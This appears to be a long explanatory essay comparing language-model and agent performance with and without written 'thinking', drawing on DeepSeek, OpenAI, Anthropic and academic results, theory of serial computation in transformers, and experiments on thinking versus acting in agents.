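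BrowseComp could be another exception. DeepSeek gives no score for it without thinking, but V4-Flash rose from 53.5% in high mode to 73.2% in max, an odds ratio of 2.4 from extra effort alone. V4-Pro gained much less, from 80.4% to 83.4%. DeepSeek's chat product doesn't provide the missing comparison either, because the model runs its own searches when thinking is on, whereas a program fetches web pages for it when thinking is off. The answers are better with thinking on, but some of the improvement may come from the different way of searching.

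### Could the test conditions explain the gap?

The 8,000-token limit on mathematics problems probably cost the non-thinking mode some correct answers. But to bring V4-Pro's odds ratio on HMMT down to the 1.49 of SWE-bench Verified, the non-thinking score would have to be

$$\frac{19.8/1.49}{1 + 19.8/1.49} \approx 93\%$$

where 19.8 is the model's odds of success in max mode. The limit would have had to cost it about 61 percentage points. A non-thinking mode that scored 93% with more room would almost certainly be doing so by reasoning at length inside its answers, which is thinking in all but name.

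The prompts differed too. In max mode, both models received a system prompt with instructions to break down each problem and check their reasoning against edge cases. V4-Pro also received a different mathematics prompt, which required a rigorous proof. High mode had neither addition, yet V4-Pro scored 94.0% on HMMT, for an odds ratio of 34, so the extra instructions explain little of the mathematics gain.

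The non-thinking scores are harder to interpret. Without thinking, V4-Flash beats V4-Pro on HMMT, 40.8% to 31.7%, though it has less than a fifth of the parameters. It also leads on IMOAnswerBench, but V4-Pro leads on both with thinking on. The larger model is unlikely to have less mathematical ability, so the difference may come from how much working each model learned to include in an ordinary answer. DeepSeek's length penalties differed by mode, and a model that had learned to answer briefly would do badly on these problems. The mathematics ratios therefore depend partly on DeepSeek's choices about non-thinking mode. If V4-Pro had matched V4-Flash's 40.8% without thinking, its odds ratio on HMMT would have been 29 instead of 43.

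None of this comes close to closing a gap between 1.5 and 11 or more, but it does mean the exact size of the mathematics gain isn't worth much attention.

### GPT-5 and Claude

Comparisons of OpenAI's GPT-5 "with and without thinking" are less direct, because they may compare two sets of weights. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025) describes the version in ChatGPT as a fast model for most questions, a separate reasoning model for harder ones, and a router that chooses between them. For developers, the name GPT-5 refers to the reasoning model, which has a "minimal" effort setting, and OpenAI offers ChatGPT's non-reasoning model under a separate name. *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025) states that GPT-5 at minimal effort is a different model from that non-reasoning one.

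The developer post lists GPT-5 at high effort alongside o3 and GPT-4.1, an earlier OpenAI model without reasoning. The customer-service tests come from tau2-bench, a successor to tau-bench.

| Test | GPT-4.1 (%) | o3 (%) | GPT-5 (%) | Odds ratio, GPT-4.1 → GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMMT 2025 | 28.9 | 81.7 | 93.3 | 34 |
| AIME 2025 | 46.4 | 88.9 | 94.6 | 20 |
| SWE-bench Verified (477 tasks) | 54.6 | 69.1 | 74.9 | 2.5 |
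| Tau2-bench, airline | 56.0 | 64.8 | 62.6 | 1.3 |
| Tau2-bench, retail | 74.0 | 80.2 | 81.1 | 1.5 |
| Tau2-bench, telecom | 34.0 | 58.2 | 96.7 | 57 |

GPT-5's odds ratio of 34 on HMMT lies between the two that DeepSeek's models got from thinking alone, but its 2.5 on SWE-bench Verified is well above DeepSeek's 1.3 to 1.5. We would expect this if thinking supplies nearly all of the mathematics gain but only part of the software gain. If thinking multiplied GPT-5's odds of fixing a bug by 1.5, other improvements must have multiplied them by another 1.7. The comparison is only suggestive because it spans two developers and two years of contests.

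The telecom test shows that results on an agent test can improve as much as those in mathematics. The agent's job is harder in this test because the simulated customer can also change the state of the system. The odds of success were only 2.7 times as high for o3 as for GPT-4.1, but 21 times as high for GPT-5 as for o3. Since o3 was already a reasoning model, most of the improvement didn't come from the introduction of thinking.

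*DeepSeek-V4* includes one small comparison of Claude Opus 4.5 with and without thinking. DeepSeek collected about 200 difficult tasks from the daily work of more than 50 of its engineers, including new features, bug fixes and diagnostics, and kept 30 after quality checks. Claude passed 70% of them without thinking and 73% with it, a difference of one task. This agrees with the DeepSeek results, but 30 tasks are too few to rule out a moderate gain from thinking.

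Newer reports don't always include a non-thinking mode. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* compares scores at effort levels from 25 to 100, and over that range the agent tests gained about as much as the reasoning tests. The large gap in the V4 results is between no thinking and some thinking, and it may not appear when a model that already thinks is set to think more.

### Puzzles of controlled difficulty

Difficulty could also explain why thinking helps more on some tests than on others. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, studied this with puzzles whose size they could adjust. They tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking on and off, and compared R1 with V3, which share a base network. The four puzzles were:

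- **Tower of Hanoi**, in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With $n$ disks it takes at least $2^n - 1$ moves.
- **Checker Jumping**, in which red and blue checkers in a row have to swap sides. With $n$ of each colour it takes at least $(n+1)^2 - 1$ moves.
- **River Crossing**, in which pairs of clients and their bodyguards cross a river in a small boat. No client may be with someone else's bodyguard unless their own is present.
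- **Blocks World**, in which the player rearranges stacks of blocks.

The models had to write out every move, and a simulator checked each one. Shojaee and colleagues ran each model 25 times at each puzzle size, with up to 64,000 tokens per attempt.

The results fell into three ranges of difficulty. On small puzzles, the models without thinking did as well as the reasoning models or better, and used fewer tokens. On medium puzzles, the reasoning models were more accurate. On large puzzles, every model's accuracy fell to zero, though the reasoning models reached zero at a larger size.

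The text of Claude's thinking helps explain the results in the first two ranges. On easy puzzles, Claude often found the right solution early and then explored wrong ones. On medium puzzles, it explored wrong solutions first and usually found the right one late.

The third range attracted most of the attention. As the puzzles approached the size at which accuracy collapsed, the reasoning models began to use fewer thinking tokens, though most were far below their token limit. Even when the models were given the solution method for Tower of Hanoi and Checker Jumping, accuracy collapsed at about the same size. Shojaee and colleagues took these results as signs of a basic limit on what reasoning models can do.

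Critics replied that some of the failures came from the design of the test. A Tower of Hanoi puzzle with 13 disks needs 8,191 moves, and if each move takes about 8 tokens to write, the solution needs more than 65,000 tokens, which is over the limit. No model could have solved it in the required format, however well it reasoned. They also objected that some of the River Crossing puzzles have no solution. For puzzles with more than three pairs, the boat held three people, which is too few to get six or more pairs across under these rules.

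Both objections are right about the largest puzzles, but they don't explain why the models began to fail on smaller ones. The models started to fail at Tower of Hanoi with 8 disks, which takes 255 moves, or about 2,000 tokens by the same estimate. Claude failed at River Crossing with three pairs, which can be solved in 11 moves. Shojaee and colleagues suggested that large River Crossing puzzles are rare on the web, so the models may have seen few of them in training.

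For agents, the more important objection is that the models couldn't use tools, even though a short program can solve Tower of Hanoi at any size. The collapse shows that models are unreliable at writing out thousands of steps, but an agent with a computer seldom needs to do that.

Shojaee and colleagues also compared models using the same total number of tokens. They gave the non-thinking models several attempts at each problem and counted it as solved if any attempt was right. The advantage of thinking nearly disappeared on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, but was visible on the 2024 AIME and larger on the 2025 one. The newer contest may need more reasoning, or the models may have seen some of the older problems in training. Human contestants did better in 2025, which suggests that the models had seen older problems. Counting any correct attempt also overstates how well the non-thinking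 models would do in practice, where someone has to recognise which attempt is right.

### Does difficulty explain the agent results?

Thinking helps DeepSeek's V4-Pro much more on LiveCodeBench than on Terminal-Bench or SWE-bench Pro, although its scores without thinking are similar on all three. Thinking raises its score from 56.8% to 93.5% on LiveCodeBench, from 59.1% to 67.9% on Terminal-Bench and from 52.1% to 55.4% on SWE-bench Pro. All three tests involve code, so neither the starting score nor the subject can account for the difference. This rough comparison suggests that the agent tests don't show small gains just because their tasks are too easy or too hard, even if thinking helps most at medium difficulty.

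Two tests with the same average score may contain very different mixtures of tasks. Suppose a model always solves half the tasks in a test, has no chance at another 40%, and could solve the remaining 10% by thinking. Thinking could then raise its score from 50% to at most 60%. If agent tests have a smaller share of tasks that thinking could solve than sets of contest problems do, the small gains partly reflect the choice of tasks. A task might be out of reach because the agent lacks some knowledge or misreads an ambiguous request, and more thinking may not fix either.

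One could test this by sorting the agent tasks by how often the model solves them without thinking and measuring the gain within each group, but the published averages are too coarse for that. They do show that thinking doesn't always help more on harder tests. SWE-bench Pro is harder than SWE-bench Verified for both V4 models, yet thinking raises their scores less on it. In mathematics, thinking helps more on Apex Shortlist than on HMMT, which is easier.

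### When a model trained to think has to do without it

A same-model comparison measures what a particular model loses without thinking. It doesn't show how well a model could do if its developer had trained it never to think. A model that learned to work through problems in its thinking may do badly when it has to answer at once.

*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) trained models to compare research ideas and predict which would succeed. Before any training on the task, a Qwen3 model with 8 billion parameters scored 2.7% without thinking and 20.1% with it on a test set built by another group, an odds ratio of 9. Most of this gap came from a lack of practice at answering directly. After being trained to answer directly, the model scored 63.4%. Four versions trained to reason first scored between 56.5% and 67.5%. Two of them did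 worse than the direct version, and the best had odds of a correct answer only 1.2 times as high.

Removing the thinking can also disrupt a model in ways that have little to do with reasoning. *Why2Speak* (2026) examined models that decide whether to intervene. With its reasoning removed, the base model intervened almost every time. Replacing the reasoning with neutral filler of the same length changed even more decisions, but keeping the first half of the real reasoning moved them back toward the original ones. *Why2Speak* concluded that the content of the reasoning had a modest effect, and that deleting the reasoning makes this effect look larger than it is.

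Both problems should affect DeepSeek's non-thinking mode less, because the company trained that mode directly instead of cutting the thinking out afterwards. But it still shares its weights with the thinking modes, so a separate model trained only to answer directly might score higher. If so, the DeepSeek results overstate how much thinking is needed. This is probably a bigger concern for mathematics than for agent tasks, where the non-thinking scores are close to the thinking ones.

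A same-model comparison also leaves out whatever reasoning training adds to the answers a model gives without thinking. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026), which tested whether models can track what other people believe, points out that Claude with thinking off differs from its base model. It has still been through reasoning training, which by Epoch AI's rough estimate accounted for about half of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's gain on mathematics and science. So reasoning training may have made V4 a much better agent even with thinking off, although the V4 results show only small agent gains from turning thinking on.

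### Training two versions of the same model

Researchers can avoid these problems by training separate models to answer with and without reasoning, and testing each as it was trained. In *When Does Reasoning Matter?*, Boizard, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues (2025) took this approach. They had a large model answer the same questions with its reasoning switched on and off, which produced 1.6 million pairs of answers. They then trained small models to imitate one kind of answer or the other, without reinforcement learning. The small models came in five sizes, from 0.5 billion to 14 billion parameters.

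Both versions started from the same network and saw the same questions, so neither the data nor the size of the model can explain a difference between them. The reasoning versions did better but wrote longer answers, which made them more expensive to train and run.

Boizard and colleagues tested the models on 12 benchmarks, six in mathematics and six on general tasks, with half of each group multiple-choice and half open-ended. On both kinds of mathematics test and on the open-ended general tests, a 3-billion-parameter model trained with reasoning matched or came close to a 14-billion-parameter model trained without it. Reasoning helped less consistently on general multiple-choice questions, which covered common sense and miscellaneous facts, and the smallest models did about as well without it.

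The open-ended general tasks, which covered reading comprehension and following instructions, showed a gain even though Sprague and colleagues had found that prompting models to reason helped little with reading comprehension. Training a model to reason may help where prompting it to reason doesn't. Another possible explanation is that small models learn more from longer examples.

Boizard and colleagues also varied the share of training answers that contained reasoning. Accuracy on general multiple-choice questions stopped rising once that share reached a quarter, while accuracy on open-ended mathematics kept rising until the share reached 100%.

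They also trained some models only on mathematics questions, which shows how well reasoning learned there carries over to other work. On mathematics tests, reasoning answers beat direct ones from about 1.5 billion parameters upward. On general tasks, reasoning helped only models with at least 7 billion parameters when the questions were multiple-choice, and only the 14-billion-parameter model when they were open-ended. This fits the early history of R1, whose reinforcement learning on mathematics and contest programming did little to improve its software repair, although R1 is far larger than any of these models.

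For a given amount of training compute, a larger model trained without reasoning was an efficient choice on every kind of task. Reasoning became competitive only at larger sizes, where the performance of models without it had begun to level off. A developer with a fixed amount of compute might therefore do better to train a larger model without reasoning than to teach a small one to reason.

This is the best controlled experiment described here, and like the V4 results, it shows the largest gains in open-ended mathematics. But none of its 12 benchmarks involves repairing software or using tools, so the V4 scores are still better evidence about agents.

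## What serial computation is left to an agent that does not think before it acts?

With thinking switched off, DeepSeek-V4-Pro keeps most of its score on agent tests but loses most of it on competition mathematics. One likely reason is that an agent still has more ways to deliberate serially. Serial deliberation can happen in the layers of the network, in the thinking text, and in an agent's loop of actions and results. Switching thinking off removes only the thinking text. A model that has to answer a mathematics problem at once then has only its layers, while an agent also has its loop, which may run for hundreds of rounds.

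### What a model can work out in one pass

A transformer processes all the tokens of a text in parallel, and within one pass information moves only upward through the layers. Any chain of steps longer than the layers allow has to go through written tokens.

Theorists study this limit by comparing transformers with circuits, which are networks of simple logic gates. The class TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits of a fixed depth can solve however long the input becomes, as long as the number of gates doesn't grow too fast. A transformer that answers immediately can solve only problems in this class. Under standard conjectures, that rules out some simple-sounding tasks, such as deciding whether any route connects two points in a large network. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how far written steps lift the limit for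 an input of $n$ tokens:

- With about $\log n$ steps, the model gains little. Merrill and Sabharwal found no concrete reasoning problem on which so few steps would help.
- With a number of steps proportional to $n$, it can imitate any finite-state machine, a device that reads symbols one at a time and keeps track of which of a fixed set of states it is in.
- With a number of steps that grows as a power of $n$, it can solve every problem that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time, and no others.

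Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, proved that a transformer of fixed depth with $T$ written steps can solve any problem that a circuit of $T$ gates can solve. They also trained transformers on four tasks. One was modular addition, which suits parallel computation, and even very shallow networks can do it without written steps. The other three included iterated squaring, in which the model repeatedly squares a number and takes the remainder after a division. On these three tasks, models without written steps needed a great many layers or failed altogether, while a few layers were enough for models with written steps.

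Making the network wider is a poor substitute. According to *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025), a transformer of fixed depth would probably need a width that grows faster than any power of the text's length to solve problems outside TC⁰.

These theorems describe what happens as inputs grow without limit, but a real network can do a lot in one pass. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, estimated how much by counting the longest chain of elementary operations between one written token and the next, where each operation takes at most two numbers. Adding four numbers takes two steps, because a circuit can add two pairs at the same time and then add the results. They calculated upper bounds of 4,490 steps for the version of Google's Gemma 3 with 1 billion parameters and 11,662 for the one with 27 billion. The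 larger model's bound is only 2.6 times as high, although it has 27 times the parameters.

Serial depth per token has also grown slowly. Using a slightly different count, Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (*An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, 2026) found no open reasoning model above 17,000 steps per token. Developers have instead lengthened the chain of serial steps by having models write more.

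Liu, Preechakul and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* that many real problems need long chains of computation, and they illustrate this with sudoku. A team could fill in many of the blanks in an easy puzzle independently, but extra people don't speed up a hard one, because each blank depends on others. They think most mathematics problems are like the hard puzzle, and cite results from four mathematics benchmarks on which one long chain of reasoning beat a majority vote among shorter ones that used the same number of tokens.

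Liu and colleagues put sequential decisions in the same category, and prove that in some decision problems choosing even a nearly optimal action requires serial computation. The theory therefore gives no reason to think that agents need less serial computation than mathematicians do. But it deals with worst cases, and they acknowledge that many everyday instances of a hard problem may have shortcuts and that an approximate answer is often good enough.

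### Counting the steps in a bug fix and a competition problem

Suppose one model has to solve an AIME problem and another has to fix a bug in 50 actions. Without thinking, the first writes its answer one digit per token, which takes at most three passes through the network. The second writes commands and edits that average 40 tokens each. With thinking, the first thinks for 20,000 tokens and the second for 200 before each action. These numbers are made up for illustration.

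| | AIME problem | Bug fix |
|---|---|---|
| Passes without thinking | 3 | 50 × 40 = 2,000 |
| Thinking tokens | 20,000 | 50 × 200 = 10,000 |
| Passes with thinking | 20,003 | 12,000 |
| Increase from thinking | about 6,700-fold | 6-fold |

If both models had the depth of the largest Gemma 3, the model answering the mathematics question in one shot could take at most 35,000 elementary steps in sequence, while the agent could take about 23 million without thinking before it acts.

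This count is generous to the agent because most of the tokens in a command carry out a decision that the model has already made. Once it has written half of a file name, for example, the rest follows. A stricter count would allow one useful pass per action, or 50 for the whole job. Thinking would then lengthen the agent's chain about 200-fold and the mathematics chain, with one pass for the answer, about 20,000-fold. On either count, thinking lengthens the mathematics chain far more than the agent's, though the size of the difference depends heavily on the assumptions. An agent that thought for 2,000 tokens before each action would get a 51-fold increase on the generous count.

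An agent that does not think before it acts also has to commit to an action after each short burst of computation, and it finds out whether the idea was good only by trying it. A mathematician, by contrast, can go back without consequence after discovering halfway down the page that an approach fails.

### What tools take over

The table leaves out the work that tools do. In the earlier calendar example, the agent learned from two failed tests that its first edit had broken something else. To predict those failures without running any code, a model would have to trace the program step by step.

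For some programs, nobody can avoid that tracing. Liu and colleagues give the example of Rule 110, a row of cells that are each on or off. Eight rules determine the next row from the current one, and the only general way to find a cell in the thousandth row is to work through the rows before it. A model confined to text has to write those rows out, but an agent can write a ten-line program, have the computer's processor work through the rows, and read the answer. This fits Sprague and colleagues' finding that passing a plan to an outside program usually worked better than having the model carry it out in writing.

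Tools also store results, so once an agent has put a conclusion into a function or a file, it may no longer need the reasoning behind it. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *When Can Agents Forget Their Reasoning?*, tested this with DeepSeek-V4-Flash on 260 long tasks in coding, office work, security and web use. After each step, a second model scored every block of the agent's latest thinking by how predictable its wording was, and a program deleted the most predictable 80%. The average reward did not fall (it was 0.699 without the deletions and 0.718 with them), and the agent read 25.5% fewer input tokens.

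Wang and colleagues then looked at where the agent's conclusions were stored. When a conclusion existed only in the thinking, the agent later went back over its reasoning or plan in 67.3% of cases, compared with 36.2% when the conclusion had already reached code, a file or a tool's output. Harder tasks might explain some of this difference, but controlled tests gave consistent results. Deleting the latest reasoning lowered the score, while clearing the reasoning after the agent had written the relevant code did not change the final score. Because the agent still thought before each new action in all of these tests, they show that the loop can carry old conclusions forward, but not that it can replace new thinking.

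Tools help much less when trying something has consequences. An agent can run a test to see whether it passes, but issuing a refund won't show whether company policy allows it. Tools also help much less with judgments that no program can check, such as whether a design will be easy to maintain.

### Adding written reasoning to the loop

Several experiments have varied how much reasoning an agent writes between actions. The best-known early one is *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022), which gave PaLM-540B, a Google language model that predates reasoning models, a few examples of solved tasks. In one version, the examples alternated written thoughts with actions. Another version used the same examples with the thoughts removed.

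On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles, the agent scored 25.7% without thoughts and 27.4% with them. On Fever, which asks whether Wikipedia supports a claim, it scored 58.9% without thoughts and 60.9% with them. On both, the odds of a correct answer were about 1.09 times as high with thoughts. Reasoning without actions scored 29.4% on HotpotQA, better than either agent, but only 56.3% on Fever, where looking up the facts mattered more.

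Yao and colleagues also reported consistent gains from thoughts in ALFWorld, a text game about household chores, and on WebShop, a simulated shopping site. In one ALFWorld game, an agent without thoughts failed to recognize that a sink held no pepper shaker and kept issuing nonsensical actions. *ReAct* highlights larger improvements, of 34 percentage points on ALFWorld and 10 on WebShop, but these are over agents trained by imitation or reinforcement learning, so they don't measure the value of the thoughts.

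*On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) later questioned whether the thoughts mattered. It concluded that ReAct's performance on tasks such as ALFWorld came from the close resemblance between the examples in the prompt and the task. Small changes to the examples, such as replacing words with synonyms, hurt performance. ReAct is now more important as the origin of a common agent design than as evidence about deliberation.

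In 2025, Anthropic tried something similar with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It gave the model a "think" tool that takes a piece of text and adds it to the log. Simon Willison wrote in *The "think" tool*, "This tool does nothing at all." It was meant to let Claude reason after seeing the result of an action, whereas Claude's built-in extended thinking took place before it began its response, when it might not yet have the information it needed.

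On the airline part of tau-bench, Claude's score rose from 37.0% to 57.0%, an odds ratio of 2.3, when it had both the tool and a prompt full of examples of how to reason about airline requests. The prompt probably explains much of the gain. With the tool alone, the improvement was smaller and about the same as with extended thinking. On the retail part, where the company rules are simpler, the tool alone raised the score from 78.3% to 81.2%, an odds ratio of 1.2. With extended thinking, Claude scored 77.0%, slightly below the baseline.

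Anthropic also added a version of the tool to its setup for SWE-bench, where it improved performance by 1.6% on average. The gain is small, but with 30 runs with the tool and 144 without it, it is very unlikely to be due to chance. Anthropic has since improved extended thinking and now recommends it over the tool in most cases.

In a third experiment, the Chinese AI company MiniMax (2025) tested its reasoning model M2 with earlier thinking either kept or dropped as the agent worked.

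| Test | Earlier thinking dropped (%) | Kept (%) | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 67.2 | 69.4 | 1.1 |
| xBench | 66.0 | 72.0 | 1.3 |
| GAIA | 67.9 | 75.7 | 1.5 |
| BrowseComp | 31.4 | 44.0 | 1.7 |
| Tau2-bench | 64 | 87 | 3.8 |

Software repair gained the least and customer service by far the most. The findings of Wang and colleagues suggest why. Most of what an agent learns while fixing a bug ends up in edited files and test results, which it can reread. An agent dealing with a customer may have worked out which rules apply and what it still has to ask, but those conclusions are stored only in its thinking. The same is true of web research, where an agent needs to remember which leads it has ruled out and why.

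M2 works best when it can see its earlier thinking, so its performance may also have dropped because removing that thinking changed the format it was used to. MiniMax published the figures to persuade developers to pass the thinking back to the model, so it had no reason to look for tasks where removing it did no harm. M2 could still do new thinking before every action in both conditions, so the table probably understates what it would lose with no thinking at all.

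The experiments suggest that "agent tasks" is too broad a category. Written reasoning adds little to software repair in Anthropic's, MiniMax's and DeepSeek's tests. It can matter much more in customer service, where an agent has to apply a long list of rules correctly and cannot run a test suite to check whether it has misread one.

### How much a non-thinking model still reasons

A model in non-thinking mode can still reason in its answer, as DeepSeek-V4 does, and some models write thousands of tokens that way. Agents can also write a plan in a message before the next command, in a code comment, or in a notes file. A good comparison of thinking and non-thinking modes would report everything the model wrote in each, but published comparisons rarely do.

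In *Measuring no CoT math time horizon (single forward pass)*, Ryan Greenblatt (2025) had models answer easy mathematics problems immediately, with no written steps. He reported a 50% time horizon, which is the time a human would need for problems that a model should solve half the time. For Claude Opus 4.5, one of the strongest models of the time, it was about 3.5 minutes, and the horizon had been doubling roughly every nine months. These figures are approximate because the human times were a model's estimates of how long a typical AIME contestant would need. For comparison, AIME contestants get three hours for 15 problems, an average of 12 minutes each.

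The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that newer models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. A month earlier, OpenAI's researchers had found that this ability closely tracks improvements in pre-training. Greater depth is unlikely to be the main cause. Sheffield and colleagues found that open models have grown little in depth, and they quote OpenAI's chief scientist as stating that the depth of its frontier models is within a factor of two of that of GPT-4, which dates from 2023. Models seem to have learned to do more with roughly the same number of layers. They may recall a result they once had to derive, or combine several steps of reasoning in one pass.

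Future models could do more serial computation without writing out their thinking. A looped transformer runs the text through the same layers several times before it produces a token. A latent-reasoning model passes its internal state directly from one step to the next, so its hidden chain of computation can grow as long as a written one would. Good results from such a model with written thinking switched off would no longer be evidence that the task needed little deliberation.

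## Does an agent do better by thinking more or by acting more?

An agent can use extra computation to think longer before each action or to take more actions. Thinking makes better use of the information the agent already has, while an action can bring in new information, such as a test result or a web page. In experiments from 2025, acting more mostly worked better, but the models tested are now several generations old. Tests of newer models at several levels of reasoning effort give more mixed results.

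### Nine agent benchmarks at two levels of effort

*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* reports 21,730 runs of nine models on nine benchmarks, at a total cost of about $40,000. Three benchmarks involve using the web (Online Mind2Web, AssistantBench and GAIA) and three involve scientific research (CORE-Bench, ScienceAgentBench and SciCode). The other three are 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, the airline part of tau-bench, and USACO, a set of programming contest problems.

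Four of the models ran at two levels of reasoning effort. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Sonnet 4 and Opus 4.1 ran without thinking and at high effort, and o4-mini, a small OpenAI reasoning model, ran at low and high effort. In 21 of 36 comparisons (58%), the higher level gave equal or lower accuracy.

The paper's abstract describes this as higher effort "reducing accuracy in the majority of runs", but the 21 cases include ties. If effort made no difference, we would still expect about half of the comparisons, or slightly more because of ties, to come out equal or lower. So the count shows no consistent benefit, but it is only weak evidence of harm. Most of the scores also came from single runs. The comparison can't show what much longer thinking would do, because "high" effort gave the Claude models only 4,096 tokens of thinking, whereas DeepSeek-V4's max mode allowed up to 384,000 on reasoning tests.

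Some kinds of action seem to be worth the time. In the logs from three of the benchmarks, agents that used tools to check their work, for example by writing a test, were between 13% and 87% more likely to succeed. This may be partly because work is easier to check on tasks the agents can already do.

nilenso's *Reference Tables*, an analysis of 1,460 runs on SWE-bench Pro, has a similar result with a similar problem. Claude Sonnet 4.5 spent 30% of its steps on verification and solved 43.7% of the tasks, while GPT-5 spent 5% and solved 36.3%. But about a fifth of GPT-5's steps failed, mostly because of malformed commands and other trouble with tools, which could explain the difference just as well.

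### Overthinking

Cuadron, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Danger of Overthinking*, argued that reasoning models rely too much on their own predictions and too little on feedback. They ran 19 models on SWE-bench Verified in an agent loop and looked for three patterns:

- **Analysis paralysis**, in which the agent keeps planning and does very little.
- **Rogue actions**, in which it issues several dependent commands at once without waiting to see whether the first one worked.
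- **Premature disengagement**, in which it stops because it predicts the outcome instead of checking it.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored each run for overthinking from 0 to 10, without being shown whether the fix had worked. Four experts also scored 20 of the runs, and their scores correlated strongly with Claude's. Reasoning models averaged 3.5 and other models 2.2. Each additional point was associated with a success rate about 7.9 percentage points lower for reasoning models and 15.9 percentage points lower for the others.

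The correlation is strong, but it compares different models, and weaker models may both fail more and overthink more. Cuadron and colleagues found that overthinking scores rose as models got smaller. The score also doesn't measure how much a model thinks. OpenAI hides o1's reasoning, so the judge could see only o1's actions. The score also counts sending several commands at once as overthinking, though that is a mistake in acting, however long the model thought beforehand.

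When Cuadron and colleagues varied o1's effort directly, more thinking helped. o1 fixed 29.1% of the bugs at high effort, compared with 21.0% at low effort, and its overthinking score was lower (2.4 against 2.8). When o1 issued commands through OpenAI's built-in function calling instead of as plain text, its success rate rose to 47.7% and its overthinking score fell to 1.05. Some of the apparent overthinking was therefore probably trouble with the command format.

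Cuadron and colleagues ran o1 twice on each task at low effort and kept the run with the lower overthinking score. This raised the success rate from 21.0% to 27.3% and cost $800, compared with $1,400 for a single high-effort run of the benchmark. Both runs used the same model on the same task, so neither can explain why the run with the lower overthinking score succeeded more often. But failure could also raise the score, since an agent whose first edits have failed may start to guess or give up.

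### Spending the same budget on thoughts or steps

A fairer test fixes the total number of tokens and varies how the agent uses them. Shen, Bai and colleagues (2025) ran this test in *Thinking vs. Doing* with the 12-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3, which is not a reasoning model. The agent had up to 30 steps for each of 62 tasks from WebArena, a set of working copies of websites such as a shop and a forum.

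Some thinking was clearly worth having. The agent succeeded on 14.8% of tasks when it only issued actions and on 23.8% when it reasoned briefly before each one, an odds ratio of 1.8. Shen and colleagues then compared three ways to spend more tokens:

- **More interaction.** When the agent declared the task finished, a prompt asked it to check again, and it could carry on working.
- **Longer thought.** A prompt told it to wait and think again before each action, up to four times.
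- **Voting.** The agent proposed three, five or seven actions at each step and took the most common one.

More interaction raised the success rate from 23% to at least 28%. Spending the same amount of computation on longer thought or voting raised it by less than three points. The agent changed its decision about 25% of the time when asked to check a finished task, and 15% of the time when asked to think again before an action. In the second case, it mostly just reordered the steps it had already planned. Shen and colleagues explain this with the example of booking a hotel. An agent that thinks hard about one hotel will still miss a better one it hasn't looked at.

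A five-point gain on 62 tasks is only about three tasks, though. The prompt to check again also told the agent to "pause and think again", so the extra steps came with extra thought. Telling a model to wait is a poor substitute for training it to think at length, so the experiment may have underestimated the benefit of longer thought.

Shen and colleagues also trained the agent by reinforcement learning, rewarding only successful runs and raising the step limit from 10 to 30 during training. On WebVoyager, a set of tasks on real websites, its success rate rose from 55.8% to 64.8%. With a fixed limit of 10 steps it reached 59.1%, and with a fixed limit of 30 it fell to 45.2% because the agent learned to take aimless steps. The agent trained with the rising limit wrote less reasoning per step as it took more steps, although the reward did not favor shorter reasoning. It still made mistakes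 that a little thought should have prevented. In one run, the task required a code repository from 2022, but the agent submitted one that it had noted was from 2021.

### Choosing when to plan

An agent doesn't have to think equally hard before every action. Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues (2025), in *Learning When to Plan*, describe the choice as a trade-off. At step $t$, the agent has an old plan $p_{t-1}$ and could write a new one, $p_t$. The benefit of doing so is the expected improvement in future reward:

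$$A_{\text{plan}} = \mathbb{E}\left[V(c_t, p_t) - V(c_t, p_{t-1})\right]$$

Here $c_t$ is everything the agent has seen so far and $V$ is the reward it can expect from following a given plan. Against this, planning has a cost:

$$C_{\text{plan}} = C_{\text{tokens}} + C_{\text{latency}} + C_{\text{noise}}, \qquad C_{\text{noise}} = k\, f\,(1 - \bar{Q})$$

The first two terms are the price of the tokens and the time they take. The third is the harm done by changing plans, which grows with the frequency of planning, $f$, and shrinks as average plan quality, $\bar{Q}$, rises. An agent that replans at every step may drop a good plan for a worse one, or go back and forth between two. So more thinking can lower an agent's score even when tokens are free, and it should do so most for models that plan badly.

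Paglieri and colleagues tested how often an agent should plan, using Llama 3.3, a 70-billion-parameter model from Meta. The agent played a survival game called Crafter and searched a network in which it could see only the part nearby. The researchers told it to plan at every step, at regular intervals, or never. In both settings, it did best when it planned at some intermediate interval.

They then trained a smaller Llama model to decide when to plan. It first imitated 1,024 games that included plans at varied intervals, then practised the game with a penalty for the tokens it used for planning. It learned to make a plan, follow it, and replan when necessary. It also learned faster than an agent trained the same way without plans, and reached the game's harder goals more consistently.

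### Thinking and movement

Thinking can also help with one part of a job and hurt another. In *How Foundational Skills Influence VLM-based Embodied Agents*, Peng, Bu and colleagues (2026) placed models in a simulated house, where they saw through a camera and moved by choosing distances and angles. With thinking on, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4 got better at describing what they saw and planning tasks with several stages, but worse at turning the camera to centre an object and walking to within a metre of an object they could see.

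Peng and colleagues suggest that long reasoning interferes with simple movements. Another possibility is that writing text doesn't help a model judge whether to turn by 20 degrees or 30. But a model can reason and still move accurately. OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model, scored highest of all 15 models on both skills, centring the object in 64.2% of trials and reaching it in 63.2%.

### Do newer models gain more from thinking?

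These results may be out of date. Gemma 3 and Llama 3.3 are not reasoning models, and o1 was an early one. Developers have since trained models on long tasks that alternate thinking with action, and tests of Anthropic's "think" tool and MiniMax's M2 suggested that reasoning between actions can help. If the training works, newer models should gain more from reasoning effort.

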